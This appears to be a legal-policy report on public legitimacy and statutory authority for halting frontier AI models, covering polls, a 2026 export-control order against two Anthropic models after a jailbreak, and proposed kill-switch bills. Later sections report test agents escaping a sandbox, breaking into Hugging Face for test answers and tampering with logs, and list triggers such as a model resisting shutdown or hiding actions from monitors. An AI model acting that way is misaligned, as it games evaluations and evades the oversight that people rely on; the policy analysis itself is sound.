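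Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule expect public opinion to restrain presidents when statutes fail to. These results suggest that in an emergency the public may not punish a president merely for bypassing Congress. If so, a statute authorizing a halt might do little to increase public acceptance on the day of the halt.

However, the comparison was a weak test of what a statute can add, because the description of the law credited only Republicans, even though Democrats controlled the House. Lowande and Rogowski chose that wording so that both versions would send the same partisan signal, but it left out the other party's agreement, which is one of the most useful things people can learn from a vote in Congress. A halt statute that passed with votes from both parties might reassure people more.

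### Whether legal authority matters

The closest test of pre-authorization varies whether the president has legal authority to act. In *Exploring Citizen Assessments of Unilateral Executive Authority* (Braman 2016), participants read a mock news article in which Obama was considering either raising the federal debt ceiling on his own or sending troops to Somalia during a famine. The article said that legal experts agreed he had the authority, agreed he lacked it, or disagreed. Participants rated how legitimate the action would be on a seven-point scale, regardless of whether they thought it was a good idea.

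*Thinking about Government Authority* reports two later experiments with national samples. One concerned a plan by Trump to withhold federal money from sanctuary cities, which decline to report undocumented immigrants to federal authorities. The other concerned a plan by Congress to cut funds to states that gave undocumented students in-state tuition. The table gives the average legitimacy ratings:

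| Participants | Who would act | Experts agree on authority | Experts divided | Experts agree there is none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 221 students, 2012 | Obama | 5.37 | 4.28 | 3.39 |
| 246 paid online participants, 2013 | Obama | 4.69 | 4.36 | 3.16 |
| About 400 adults, 2016 | Congress | 4.95 | 4.70 | 4.16 |
| About 490 adults, 2017 | Trump | 4.12 | 3.83 | 3.68 |

In Braman's two samples, legal authority affected how legitimate participants considered the action more than any other factor, including their opinion of Obama. People who were dissatisfied with him rated its legitimacy about 1.2 points lower than everyone else. Telling participants that 85 percent of Americans supported the action, instead of 15 percent, made no detectable difference. Among the online participants, legal authority had no clear effect on whether they wanted Obama to act, so they seem to have judged whether he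 was entitled to act separately from whether he should.

A halt statute would often move an AI case from the table's "divided" column to its "agree" column, because without one, lawyers would probably argue over whether some older law covered the order. That move added 1.1 points among students but only 0.3 among the online participants, who objected mainly when experts agreed that Obama had no authority.

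In the 2017 experiment, the ratings followed the same order, but the differences were small enough to be due to chance. Respondents' opinions of Trump and of sanctuary cities strongly predicted their answers, whatever they had read about the law. The manuscript offers three possible explanations: the general public may pay less attention to legal rules than Braman's earlier participants did, immigration may be a special case, or respect for the rules may have declined. The experiment on Congress is some evidence against the first two, because legal authority did matter in that experiment, which also used a national sample and an immigration dispute. But people may judge a legislature differently from a president.

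### Polls on government power over AI

Several recent polls ask about AI directly. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) surveyed 1,007 likely voters on June 10–11, just before the June 12 order against Anthropic. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) surveyed 1,690 adults a week later. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* (2026) surveyed 1,330 people. CBS News (2026) polled adults in May, and Tech Oversight Project's *National Tracking Poll #2512120* (2026) reports results from December 2025.

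| Poll | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AIPI, June 10–11, 2026 | "There should be a guaranteed 'off switch' for the most powerful AI systems." | 86% agree, 6% disagree |
| AIPI, same dates | Required or voluntary government safety review before release | 65% required, 22% voluntary |
| AIPI, same dates | A temporary ban on building more powerful systems, or no regulation | 63% ban, 17% no regulation |
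| AIPI, same dates | The same ban, or mandatory safety measures | 21% ban, 66% safety measures |
| Verasight, June 18–19, 2026 | Federal authority to block the release of an AI system found to pose a risk | 80% support |
| Verasight, same dates | Who should have the final say when government and AI companies disagree over safety | 49% government, 16% companies, 35% not sure |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, February–March 2026 | Whether government has done too little or too much to regulate AI | 65% too little, 8% too much |
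| CBS News, May 13–15, 2026 | Whether government policy will make sure AI is used appropriately | 67% probably or certainly not |
| Tech Oversight Project, December 2025 | Trust in the Trump administration "to regulate AI in a way that protects the public" | 36% a great deal or a fair amount, 55% not a lot or not at all |

Americans clearly want somebody to be able to stop a dangerous system, but the survey questions are worded in ways that make this easy to endorse. The off-switch statement leaves out who would control the switch and comes with no opposing argument. When AIPI presented arguments for and against government safety testing, 59 percent supported it. In Verasight's question, somebody has already found a risk, but finding one is often the hardest part of the decision. The question is also about blocking a release, whereas halting a model already in use may cut off people who depend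 on it.

Support also depends on which alternatives people are offered. Most voters preferred a temporary ban to no regulation, but only about a fifth preferred it to mandatory safety measures.

Many people want the power to exist but distrust the officials who would use it. Verasight asked who could better judge whether one disputed model was safe. 30 percent chose the government, 14 percent chose Anthropic, and 56 percent said they didn't know enough to answer. Giving the power to an independent agency might ease some of that distrust. According to the Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Presidential Authority*, large majorities want Congress to keep the final decision on whether agencies are independent of the president. But the Supreme Court took most of that decision away from Congress in *Trump v. Slaughter*.

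Only one of AIPI's questions comes close to testing whether a statute matters to people. AIPI told respondents that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal office that tests AI models, exists by executive action, so a future administration could weaken or abolish it. Sixty-four percent favored authorizing the office through legislation and 17 percent opposed it, with Democrats and Republicans almost equally supportive. Some supporters may simply have liked the office. AIPI can't rule this out because it didn't ask a comparison group about keeping the office without a law.

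### Why approval is not enough

Surveys measure only perceived legitimacy, the kind Max Weber described, but this kind has practical value. Braman cites research by the psychologist Tom Tyler suggesting that people are more willing to accept decisions they dislike if they think officials followed fair procedures. If people think a halt order is legitimate, an AI company's engineers may carry it out faster, and its customers may put less pressure on legislators to repeal the law.

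Public opinion can be a poor guide to normative legitimacy, however. During the Second World War, a plurality of Americans supported Franklin Roosevelt's order to intern Japanese Americans, and Congress almost unanimously passed a law to enforce it. In a 2015 survey that Reeves and Rogowski analyzed, only 19 percent approved of the internment. It wronged the people in the camps just as much when more Americans supported it. In the March 2020 survey, about 36 percent of respondents supported delaying the November election, and 32 percent supported dissolving Congress until its members could meet safely. Majority support in a poll wouldn't have given the president democratic authority to do either.

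Many voters might also call a halt illegitimate because they dislike the president, even if the order met every condition for carrying the legislature's authority forward. Most would know little about the debate behind the statute, so researchers couldn't tell from their answers whether legislators had weighed the harm to hospitals.

### What an AI experiment would have to vary

A direct test would describe the same halt to every respondent, such as the suspension of a model that threatens the power supply, and vary its legal basis. Some respondents would read that Congress had passed a law for such emergencies two years earlier. Others would read that the president relied on a decades-old law that never mentions AI, that Congress approved the halt afterwards, or that no law authorized it. Comparing responses to the new law and the old one would show whether people care that legislators considered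 AI or only that some statute applies.

The experiment should name a real president and a real opposition party, because partisanship may eliminate the penalty for acting alone. It should also vary whether the president or an agency director gives the order, whether the law leaves that person any choice, and whether hospitals lose service. Some respondents should read that opposition leaders dispute the legal basis, since people seldom learn about a statute from a neutral summary. Like Braman, the researchers should ask separately whether the halt was legitimate and whether it was a good idea.

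Small effects require large samples. For a yes-or-no question on which opinion is about evenly split, the number of people needed in each group is roughly

n = 2 × 0.25 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d²

where d is the difference the researchers want to detect, and the two numbers in parentheses correspond to the usual 5 percent significance level and an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect. For a 5-point difference, n is about 1,570, so four versions of the legal basis would need nearly 6,300 people. A 2-point difference, like the one in the student loan experiment, would take about 9,800 people in each group. Finding out whether a 5-point effect differs by another 5 points between two equally large parties would take about four times as many people as finding the effect itself.

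*Public Responses to Unilateral Policymaking* criticizes earlier experiments for mixing together a president's position, the method of carrying it out and the results. An AI experiment could separate them by asking respondents to judge the halt on the day it happens, then telling half that the danger was real and half that it was a false alarm, and asking again. If a statute passed in advance protects an official's standing only when the danger proves real, it will do little to protect an official who has to act on uncertain evidence.

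## The June 2026 order against two Anthropic models

On June 12, 2026, an American official stopped two frontier models within hours on evidence that the government did not publish. He relied on a 2018 export-control law because Congress had never passed a statute for halting AI systems. Legislators had passed the 2018 law to keep sensitive technology away from foreign rivals, without debating whether an official should be able to switch off an AI service that Americans use.

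### From Mythos to the executive order

In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with an exceptional ability to find and exploit flaws in software. It could help attackers break into computer systems or help defenders find the flaws first. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that the Trump administration opposed giving more civilians access to the model while the National Security Agency (NSA) kept using it, and that the administration later urged banks to adopt the technology.

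On June 2 President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which gave several departments 60 days to design a voluntary process for testing new models. The NSA's director would use classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models counted as "covered frontier models". Developers could then let the government examine these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. An earlier plan envisioned a 90-day review, according to Mondaq.

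The order also contains a clause disclaiming mandatory licensing. *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security* (Daily, Halse and colleagues, 2026) reports that the White House added on social media that it was not conducting oversight of AI models. However, the clause provides only that nothing in the section on voluntary testing authorizes a licensing requirement. Other provisions preserve departments' existing legal authority and deny outsiders any right to enforce the order in court. A department could therefore use a licensing power it found in an older statute without violating the order, as the Commerce Department did ten days later.

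On June 9 Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the general public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of trusted organizations could use it to defend computer systems. The voluntary process did not exist yet, although Anthropic had spent weeks testing Fable's safeguards with the American government, a British government institute and private firms. Officials had tried to stop the release and failed, according to an Axios report relayed by 9to5Mac.

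### The letter of June 12

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on June 12, a little over four hours after the government's call. From then on, the company needed a license to give any "foreign person" anywhere in the world access to either model. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties, set no end date and did not explain why the restriction was necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report.

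The letter did not bar American citizens from using the models, but they lost access too. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer to be sure of complying, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). In a later post, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company said it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Britain's AI Security Institute lost access to models it was testing. The letter also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, and Rozenshtein pointed out that a ban of this kind could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

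The letter therefore had the effect of a halt order, although it formally imposed a license requirement. A restriction on some users can become a restriction on everyone whenever a developer cannot tell the users it covers from the rest. Legislators who give an official the power to restrict some users should expect this, and could require developers to build a way to tell users apart.

### Two accounts of the jailbreak

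A jailbreak is a way of wording requests that gets a model to do something its safeguards should block. The government and Anthropic agree that an outside company found one in Fable 5. Anthropic later identified the company as Amazon, which is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. The government and Anthropic disagree about how dangerous the jailbreak was.

The fullest version of the government's case came from David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI. In Rozenshtein's summary, Sacks said the jailbreak gave users the "operability of a cyber weapon". He said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and turned to the letter reluctantly, as a last resort, after the company refused. He claimed Anthropic refused because it put its consumer product ahead of safety.

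In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, defended the decision before a House committee. He declined to confirm a newspaper report that Amazon's chief executive had warned the White House. He said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). When a member asked whether his bureau had done that evaluation, he said the job belonged to another part of the department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

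In its first account, within hours of the letter, Anthropic said that officials had given it only verbal evidence and that the technique amounted to asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. The company said this had turned up a few minor vulnerabilities that experts already knew about and that other public models could find without a jailbreak.

By June 30 Anthropic had reviewed Amazon's report with the government. Anthropic's second account added that, in one case, Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic reported that every other model it tested could write the same demonstration, including Haiku 4.5, one of its weaker models, and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model.

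If those tests are right, the shutdown took away only what an attacker could easily get elsewhere. But Anthropic ran the tests itself, had a large commercial interest in the result, and measured only what this jailbreak had produced. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model behind different safeguards, so an official could reasonably fear that someone who had found one small hole in the safeguards would soon find a bigger one and reach the hacking abilities that Anthropic had reserved for trusted partners.

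The best evidence against that fear is Anthropic's report that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. CAISI is the office Kessler named as the source of the government's assessments. If Anthropic described CAISI's view correctly, the government's experts gave little support for a worldwide shutdown, though they may have reached this view only after the letter. Neither the Amazon report nor the government's evaluation is public, so outsiders can't tell whether the halt was a false alarm.

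Anthropic doubts that any developer can currently make a model immune to jailbreaks, and argued that the government's standard, applied to everyone, would stop all new frontier models. A statute that required a halt upon any jailbreak would apply almost constantly. Anthropic has started work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a severity scale that would score a jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little work an attacker needs to do, and how easily others could find it. By Anthropic's description, the Amazon jailbreak would score low on at least the first measure. A legislature could adopt a scale like this, but should not leave the scoring to the developers of the models being judged.

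### Doubts about the motive

Anthropic and the government were already in court over a separate dispute. The company had refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance, and in February the Defense Department labeled it a "supply chain risk". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order as proof that he had been right to remove Anthropic from the Pentagon. According to Rozenshtein, the government reportedly had no plans to put similar controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities.

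Courts have since disagreed about the Pentagon's label. In August a federal judge in California ruled it unlawful retaliation (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). In September a divided appeals court in Washington ruled that the Pentagon was justified in citing national security (Law360, *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*). Neither decision was about the Commerce Department's letter, but they show why a stated reason matters. Lutnick gave none, so people who suspected revenge had nothing to check their suspicion against, and officials who had acted in good faith had no record to defend themselves with.

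### How the models came back

Lutnick loosened the restriction in stages. On June 26 he exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees, but only for Mythos 5, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Lutnick wrote in a letter that Anthropic had by then addressed the risks behind the shutdown, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Organizations defending critical infrastructure could use Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, four days before the public could use the version with more safeguards.

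Lutnick wrote in a June 30 letter that a license was "no longer required" for either model (Cybersecurity News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time, but it also blocks harmless requests from programmers more often than before.

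Besides the filter, Anthropic agreed to look for its own security flaws, coordinate future launches with the government and report malicious use, according to Steptoe. The company's list of commitments includes earlier government access to new models, staff to work beside government testers, and significant computing power for government research. Some of these commitments continued work Anthropic was already doing, so it is hard to say how much resulted from the order.

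When the FAA grounded the 737 MAX, it eventually told Boeing which repairs each plane needed. Anthropic's terms went beyond repairing a defect, because they covered models that did not exist yet. Nobody had published those terms beforehand, so another developer in the same position couldn't know what it would have to offer. An official who can stop a product indefinitely and has sole power to decide when it can return can obtain promises that no statute requires.

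### From a law on exports to a ban on use

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require a license for exports of civilian goods, software and technology that also have military uses. The department normally does this by publishing a rule that describes the controlled item. It can act faster by sending an "is informed" letter, which privately notifies one company that it needs a license for a particular kind of export. The requirement applies at once, with no public notice or comment.

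Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department has fairly regularly used these letters to restrict sales of computer chips and chipmaking equipment to China, often before publishing a broader rule. Kessler told the House committee that the letters don't need the formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments that export licenses require. One department can therefore act quickly and without persuading any other.

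Lutnick cited two sources of authority. One was a regulation on exports that might help military-intelligence agencies in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. A model that can write attack code could plausibly help such an agency, but the letter also applied to people with no apparent link to one, such as a dentist in Portugal. The other was a section of the 2018 act that allows "interim controls" on emerging technology essential to national security. On June 18, four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether he had followed the interagency and public-notice process that they said the act requires before the department identifies a technology as emerging. In their letter, the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they also asked whether he had judged other companies' models by the same standard.

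Even if both authorities applied, Lutnick still needed an export. Sending a model's weights to a server in another country would clearly be one. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States also counts as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. A Canadian engineer who worked directly with the weights of Mythos 5 at Anthropic's offices would probably receive a deemed export.

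Ordinary users send questions over the internet and get answers, but never receive the weights or the source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that this is probably not a "release", because the department explained in 2016 that a release has to reveal the underlying technology, and that a theoretical chance of access is not enough. The rules on deemed exports also exclude object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though an engineer can sometimes work out the source code from it.

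For users abroad, the law firm Mayer Brown points to three opinions that the department's export bureau issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014. Under all three, remote use of cloud software was not an export as long as no technology or source code was transferred. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote access. The bill suggests that many members thought the department lacked this power, though Congress sometimes legislates just to remove doubt.

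The government could respond that enough access to a model might amount to receiving the technology. A foreign laboratory can put a huge number of questions to a model and train its own on the answers, a method called distillation, and Anthropic has warned that Chinese developers do this to its models. But the same could be said of object code. Rozenshtein suggests instead that some of a model's answers could count as controlled technology, for example if they contain information needed to build equipment for cyberattacks. This argument is stronger because users do receive the answers. But it would support controlling dangerous answers, and Lutnick restricted the models themselves, even for harmless uses.

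The department's authority was therefore fairly secure over people who handled the weights, but doubtful over nearly everyone else. Rozenshtein had called the legal framework plausible on June 15, the day before Bloomberg published the letter. A judge reviewing the order would have had to decide what "release" means without deferring to the department, and might have applied the major questions doctrine.

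### The lawsuit that ended without a ruling

The only lawsuit over the letter came from an Anthropic customer. Legion LegalTech of San Jose, California, makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers and had built its platform on Fable 5. Some of its programmers are Canadians who work from Canada. On June 23 the company sued the federal government in Washington, asking the court to cancel the directive and saying it would also seek an injunction. It called the harm to its business "immediate, irreparable, and existential".

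Legion argued that the government had exceeded its authority under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). It also argued that Fable and its answers are "informational materials", which Congress has protected from some emergency controls. It would have been harder for Legion to argue that the evidence was weak, because the 2018 act exempts the department's export decisions from the general statute that lets courts set aside arbitrary agency decisions.

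No judge ruled on the case. Legion dropped it after Anthropic restored access, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from the law firm that represented Legion. The lawsuit was a week old when Lutnick lifted the controls, and the federal government normally has 60 days to answer a complaint. Courts can act faster on a request for an injunction, but an order that lasts eighteen days can easily end before a court rules on it.

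Anthropic had the most to lose from the letter and knew the facts best, yet it did not sue. While its models were offline, it said it was grateful to the administration for its partnership in resolving the matter. The company had confidentially filed for a public stock offering a few weeks earlier, at a valuation above $900 billion, so it had good reason to prefer a quick settlement to a long case. Justice Gorsuch's worry about businesses that face pressure from several agencies at once applies well to Anthropic, although nobody outside the company knows how much this influenced its decision not to sue.

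### GPT-5.6 and licensing by request

On June 26, the day Lutnick partly reopened Mythos 5, OpenAI announced its new model, GPT-5.6. It had planned to release the model widely, but at the government's request it began with a small group of trusted partners and told the government who they were. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called this "bad news". On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

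The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these events amount to licensing without a law. In its view, officials now decide what standards a frontier model must meet, who gets it early and when the public may have it, and OpenAI agreed because it had seen what happened to Anthropic. The Center is a liberal advocacy group critical of the president, but it accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. It objects to the secrecy. In early August the administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework that the June order called for and declined to publish it. The Center warns that under secret rules, an official could give one party's national committee early access to a powerful model before an election and deny it to the other party's.

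OpenAI's case alone is weak evidence, because no law barred the company from releasing GPT-5.6 without permission. OpenAI described the limited launch as a short-term step while it helped the administration develop a repeatable process, and it waited twelve days for approval. A developer might accept a twelve-day delay simply to stay on good terms with a government that is also a customer.

Kessler's testimony strengthens the argument. Ami Bera, a Democratic member, asked whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. Kessler replied that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't follow the path in the June order. He also expected the government to write more rules on the release of frontier models, but did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". This was the closest thing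 to an official answer on licensing, and in it he largely conceded that although developers may choose whether to take part, they have been told what officials can do if they decline.

This arrangement has less democratic legitimacy than a licensing law would. A developer that fails a statutory test can read the test, appeal and ask legislators to change it, but a developer that receives a request has no decision to appeal. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the committee, complained that the government increasingly makes major policy through private letters to single companies. Some Republican members also wondered whether the bureau relied too much on enforcement and too little on rules.

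### Other old statutes

Lawyers were looking for powers over AI in older laws well before June 2026. In 2024 the Institute for Law & AI, a research organization, reviewed several that might apply to frontier models, including export controls, IEEPA and the Defense Production Act of 1950. The Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, lets the president put military orders ahead of civilian ones, allocate materials and services for national defense, and demand information from companies. Joe Biden used this last power in 2023 to make developers report on the training of very large models, but Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

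Reporting tells the government about a model but doesn't stop it. A president might try to use the allocation power to take computing capacity away from a dangerous model, but Congress wrote the act to get things made, and a court could well find this reading as strained as Lutnick's reading of "release". Each of the older powers covers part of the problem:

| Power | What it clearly covers | Problem with using it to stop an AI service |
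|---|---|---|
| "Is informed" letters | Sending controlled technology abroad | Remote use may not be an export |
| The published list of controlled exports | Items that a rule describes | The administration rescinded the rule that would have listed model weights |
| IEEPA | Property and transactions in which foreigners have an interest, once the president declares an emergency | Congress exempted informational materials, which may include a model's answers |
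| A 2019 emergency order on information technology | Technology from foreign adversaries coming into the country | Anthropic's models are American |
| Defense Production Act | Military orders, allocation of materials and services, and information from companies | It is designed to increase production |

Lutnick chose the option on this list that required the least of him. He did not have to declare an emergency, publish a rule or get another department's signature. British ministers made a similar choice in 2020, when they used a public health law instead of the Civil Contingencies Act.

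### Speed under a borrowed law

The order worked quickly, even though Congress had passed no law on AI halts. But the conditions were easy, because Anthropic controlled access to the models, could switch them off, and obeyed the order despite considering it disproportionate. Nobody had published the weights, and the models were not resisting shutdown. The case offers little guidance on a developer that refuses, or on the autonomous systems for which Perez found there is usually no means of intervening.

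Congress's authority carries over to this halt only weakly. Legislators in 2018 foresaw that an official would have to stop sensitive technology from leaving the country, perhaps at some cost to the company selling it. They had no particular reason to consider American users losing a service because a company couldn't tell them apart from foreigners. They had publicly settled on national security as a goal, but had not discussed how much disruption at home it could justify. Members of Congress questioned officials within five weeks of the halt, but they had no written reasons to work from and could end the order only by passing a law.

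The restriction still ended in under three weeks, without court action or a vote. This fits Posner and Vermeule's expectation that politics will restrain an executive when law does not. A long ban on a leading American model could have shaken confidence in the whole industry, and Rozenshtein observed within days that both sides wanted to settle. It is equally possible that the order ended because Anthropic had fixed the problem. A single case is not enough to tell which explanation is right, and a smaller company without a famous product might have waited much longer.

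One case also cannot show whether a statute written for AI would have done better, because nobody knows how Lutnick would have acted under one. But some of the missing safeguards would have taken him almost no time. He had more than four hours between the government's call and his letter, enough time to write down the main evidence and reasons. A fourteen-day limit would not have delayed the shutdown, and it would have ended the order on June 26 unless Congress voted to extend it.

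## Statutes and bills that let officials order an AI system stopped

On July 23, 2026, about three weeks after the Commerce Department lifted its restrictions on Anthropic, members of the House of Representatives introduced two bills that would let an official halt a frontier model. The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) would give that power to the secretary of homeland security, and the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) would give it to the secretary of commerce. Either bill would remove most of the doubt about legal authority that surrounded the June order. The European Union already has a law of this kind.

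Representatives Ted Lieu (D-CA) and Nathaniel Moran (R-TX) sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) says that the government had to "awkwardly use an export law" against Anthropic and that the bill addresses both that episode and the attack on Hugging Face, but the bill's text doesn't fit either one very well.

### Which models the Kill Switch Act covers

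The bill covers an AI system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at current US cloud prices. It covers a company that operates such a system, offers it to others through a hosted service or something similar, and earned at least $500 million from "such technology" in the previous calendar year.

The bill's coverage of new models depends on what "such technology" means. If it refers to each model separately, the bill would cover no model in the year of its release. Fable 5, for example, came out in June 2026 and so earned nothing in 2025. If it refers to all of a company's large AI systems together, a big developer's new model is covered from the first day. The company-wide reading fits the bill's purpose much better, but a developer fighting an order would argue for the narrower one. On either reading, a start-up that launched its first model in February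 would not be covered until at least the following January, however dangerous the model was.

Falling prices could also exempt a model from the bill. If a model needed $150 million worth of computing and cloud prices then halved, the same computing would cost $75 million, but the model would be just as capable.

Congress would set these thresholds only provisionally. Within 90 days of enactment and every year after that, the secretary, acting through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), must update both definitions by rule. The secretary must consider the burden on small businesses, the need to cover companies whose work could advance AI in national security, what the models can do, how developers release their weights, and anything else the secretary considers relevant. The only limit the secretary can't change is an exemption for companies that provide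 a model solely for personal, academic or noncommercial use.

Regular updates make sense for a technology that changes this fast, and the Supreme Court accepted an "evolving" definition in the telephone case. But within three months, an official could replace the thresholds that legislators had debated. The FRONTIER Act is more cautious. It lets an official raise the thresholds, so that the law covers fewer developers, but not lower them. Officials therefore can't enlarge their own power, but they also can't act against a small, efficient model that turns out to be dangerous.

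### An incident that "has occurred"

The secretary may issue a halt order only after consulting the secretary of commerce and the director of national intelligence and determining that a covered incident "has occurred". The version sent to the U.S. House of Representatives lists four kinds:

- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- The system does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
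- The system conceals an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- The system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for instance by changing its own safety restrictions or gaining unauthorized access to its own weights. The bill calls this a "loss-of-control scenario".

The trigger based on deaths and damage has the same weakness as the capital trigger for banks, because it is met only after much of the harm has occurred. Strong evidence that a model is about to attack a power station would not satisfy it. Brad Carson, a supporter, praised the bill for letting the government act when a deployed system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm". But the bill uses the phrase "credible risk" only in a passage about the controls that developers might have to maintain, not in the clause on orders.

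The other three triggers are much easier to meet because they require no minimum harm. A coding agent that deletes a line from a log to hide a failed test from its monitor has concealed an action. If millions of people use a model, something like this may happen every day, and the secretary could then find a covered incident almost whenever they wanted. Charles (2026) objects in *Skynet Panic or Power Grab?* that the bill would let the government shut down AI "on a whim". This overstates the case because the secretary must consult two other officials and respond proportionately, but Congress could answer the objection by adding a minimum severity to the concealment trigger.

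The bill also does little about misuse. If a terrorist asks a model how to make a pathogen and it explains each step, the model has not resisted a shutdown, hidden anything or clearly pursued a goal of its own, so the secretary might have no power to act until ten people have died. For the same reason, the bill probably would not have authorized the June order, which concerned a jailbreak. A government lawyer could argue that a jailbroken model acts against its developer's instructions in a "high-stakes context", one of the bill's examples of lost control, but that example requires the model to pursue an unintended goal.

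### What the secretary can order

The order must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident. The secretary may tell the developer to stop running the model, cut off all users, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, or shut the system down. The bill introduces these measures with the words "may include", so the secretary could probably order others.

Under the bill, proportionality is judged against the incident rather than the disruption an order would cause. The bill's duty to consider critical infrastructure does not apply to individual orders, so a secretary could comply without asking which hospitals use the model.

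The developer must preserve the model's weights and the records of its activity, notify users as far as practicable, and confirm that it has obeyed. CISA then verifies this by audit or inspection. The records would help investigators determine later whether the halt was justified.

| Step | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Developer reports a covered incident | 15 days after learning of it |
| Developer petitions the secretary to reconsider | 48 hours after the order |
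| Secretary answers the petition | 5 days, after which silence counts as refusal |
| Developer asks the federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) for review | 60 days after the order |
| Secretary reports the order to Congress | None |
| Order ends | None |

A petition does not pause the order. A pause would defeat the order's purpose in a real emergency, but the bill also doesn't require the secretary to give the developer any reasons, so a company may have 48 hours to answer a case it has not seen. The bill treats silence as refusal, which prevents the secretary from stalling, and the developer can go to court without waiting for an answer. Unlike the 2018 export law, the bill does not exempt these orders from the general rule against arbitrary agency decisions. But it gives only the developer a right of review and does not mention customers such as Legion LegalTech.

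Congress would be even less able to check an order. The secretary's report must cover the determination, the measures and the company involved, but it could arrive months later. The order has no expiry date and needs no vote, so legislators who wanted to end it would face the retrieval problem Gorsuch described. The public might learn very little, because the bill does not require the secretary to publish orders and exempts companies' confidential submissions from freedom-of-information laws.

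The penalties would hurt small developers much more than the biggest ones. After notice and a hearing, the secretary may fine a company up to $2 million a day for most violations and up to $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. A company with annual revenue of $500 million takes in about $1.4 million a day, so the higher fine would quickly ruin it. A company with annual revenue of $50 billion takes in about $137 million a day and might pay the fine rather than comply. The attorney general's power to seek a court order is probably the stronger threat to such a company.

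Another provision weakens the duty to have a working off switch. A violation caused by a technical defect does not count if the developer corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. A developer whose switch failed during an emergency might therefore owe nothing if it repaired the switch within that time.

### The Hugging Face breach as a test

The copy of the bill on Lieu's website has a drafting stamp dated July 13, eight days before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach. The drafters probably did not have that breach in mind when they wrote the definitions, so the breach is a fair test of the definitions.

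According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company was testing its models' hacking ability with reduced safeguards and no internet access when the models found their own way onto the internet. They shared discoveries on an improvised message board and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test. The main attacker was a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, but its newly released GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

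The agents' conduct fits the bill's description of lost control, since OpenAI itself says they acted against the goals of their assigned tasks. It is less certain that their conduct meets the concealment trigger. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that agents tried to tamper with logs, but they did so to trick the program that scored the test, and that program may not count as a "monitoring mechanism".

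A bigger obstacle is that the bill excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses. Broadband Breakfast noted that the breach began inside a test of this kind, and OpenAI (2026) first wrote that the incident "occurred during an internal evaluation". The company could therefore argue that no covered incident took place. The government could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a "controlled environment", which the agents had left, and that Hugging Face never agreed to be part of a test. The government has the better argument, but the bill does not define "other structured testing", so a judge would have to decide after the order was issued. Congress could resolve this beforehand by excluding only behavior that stays inside the test environment.

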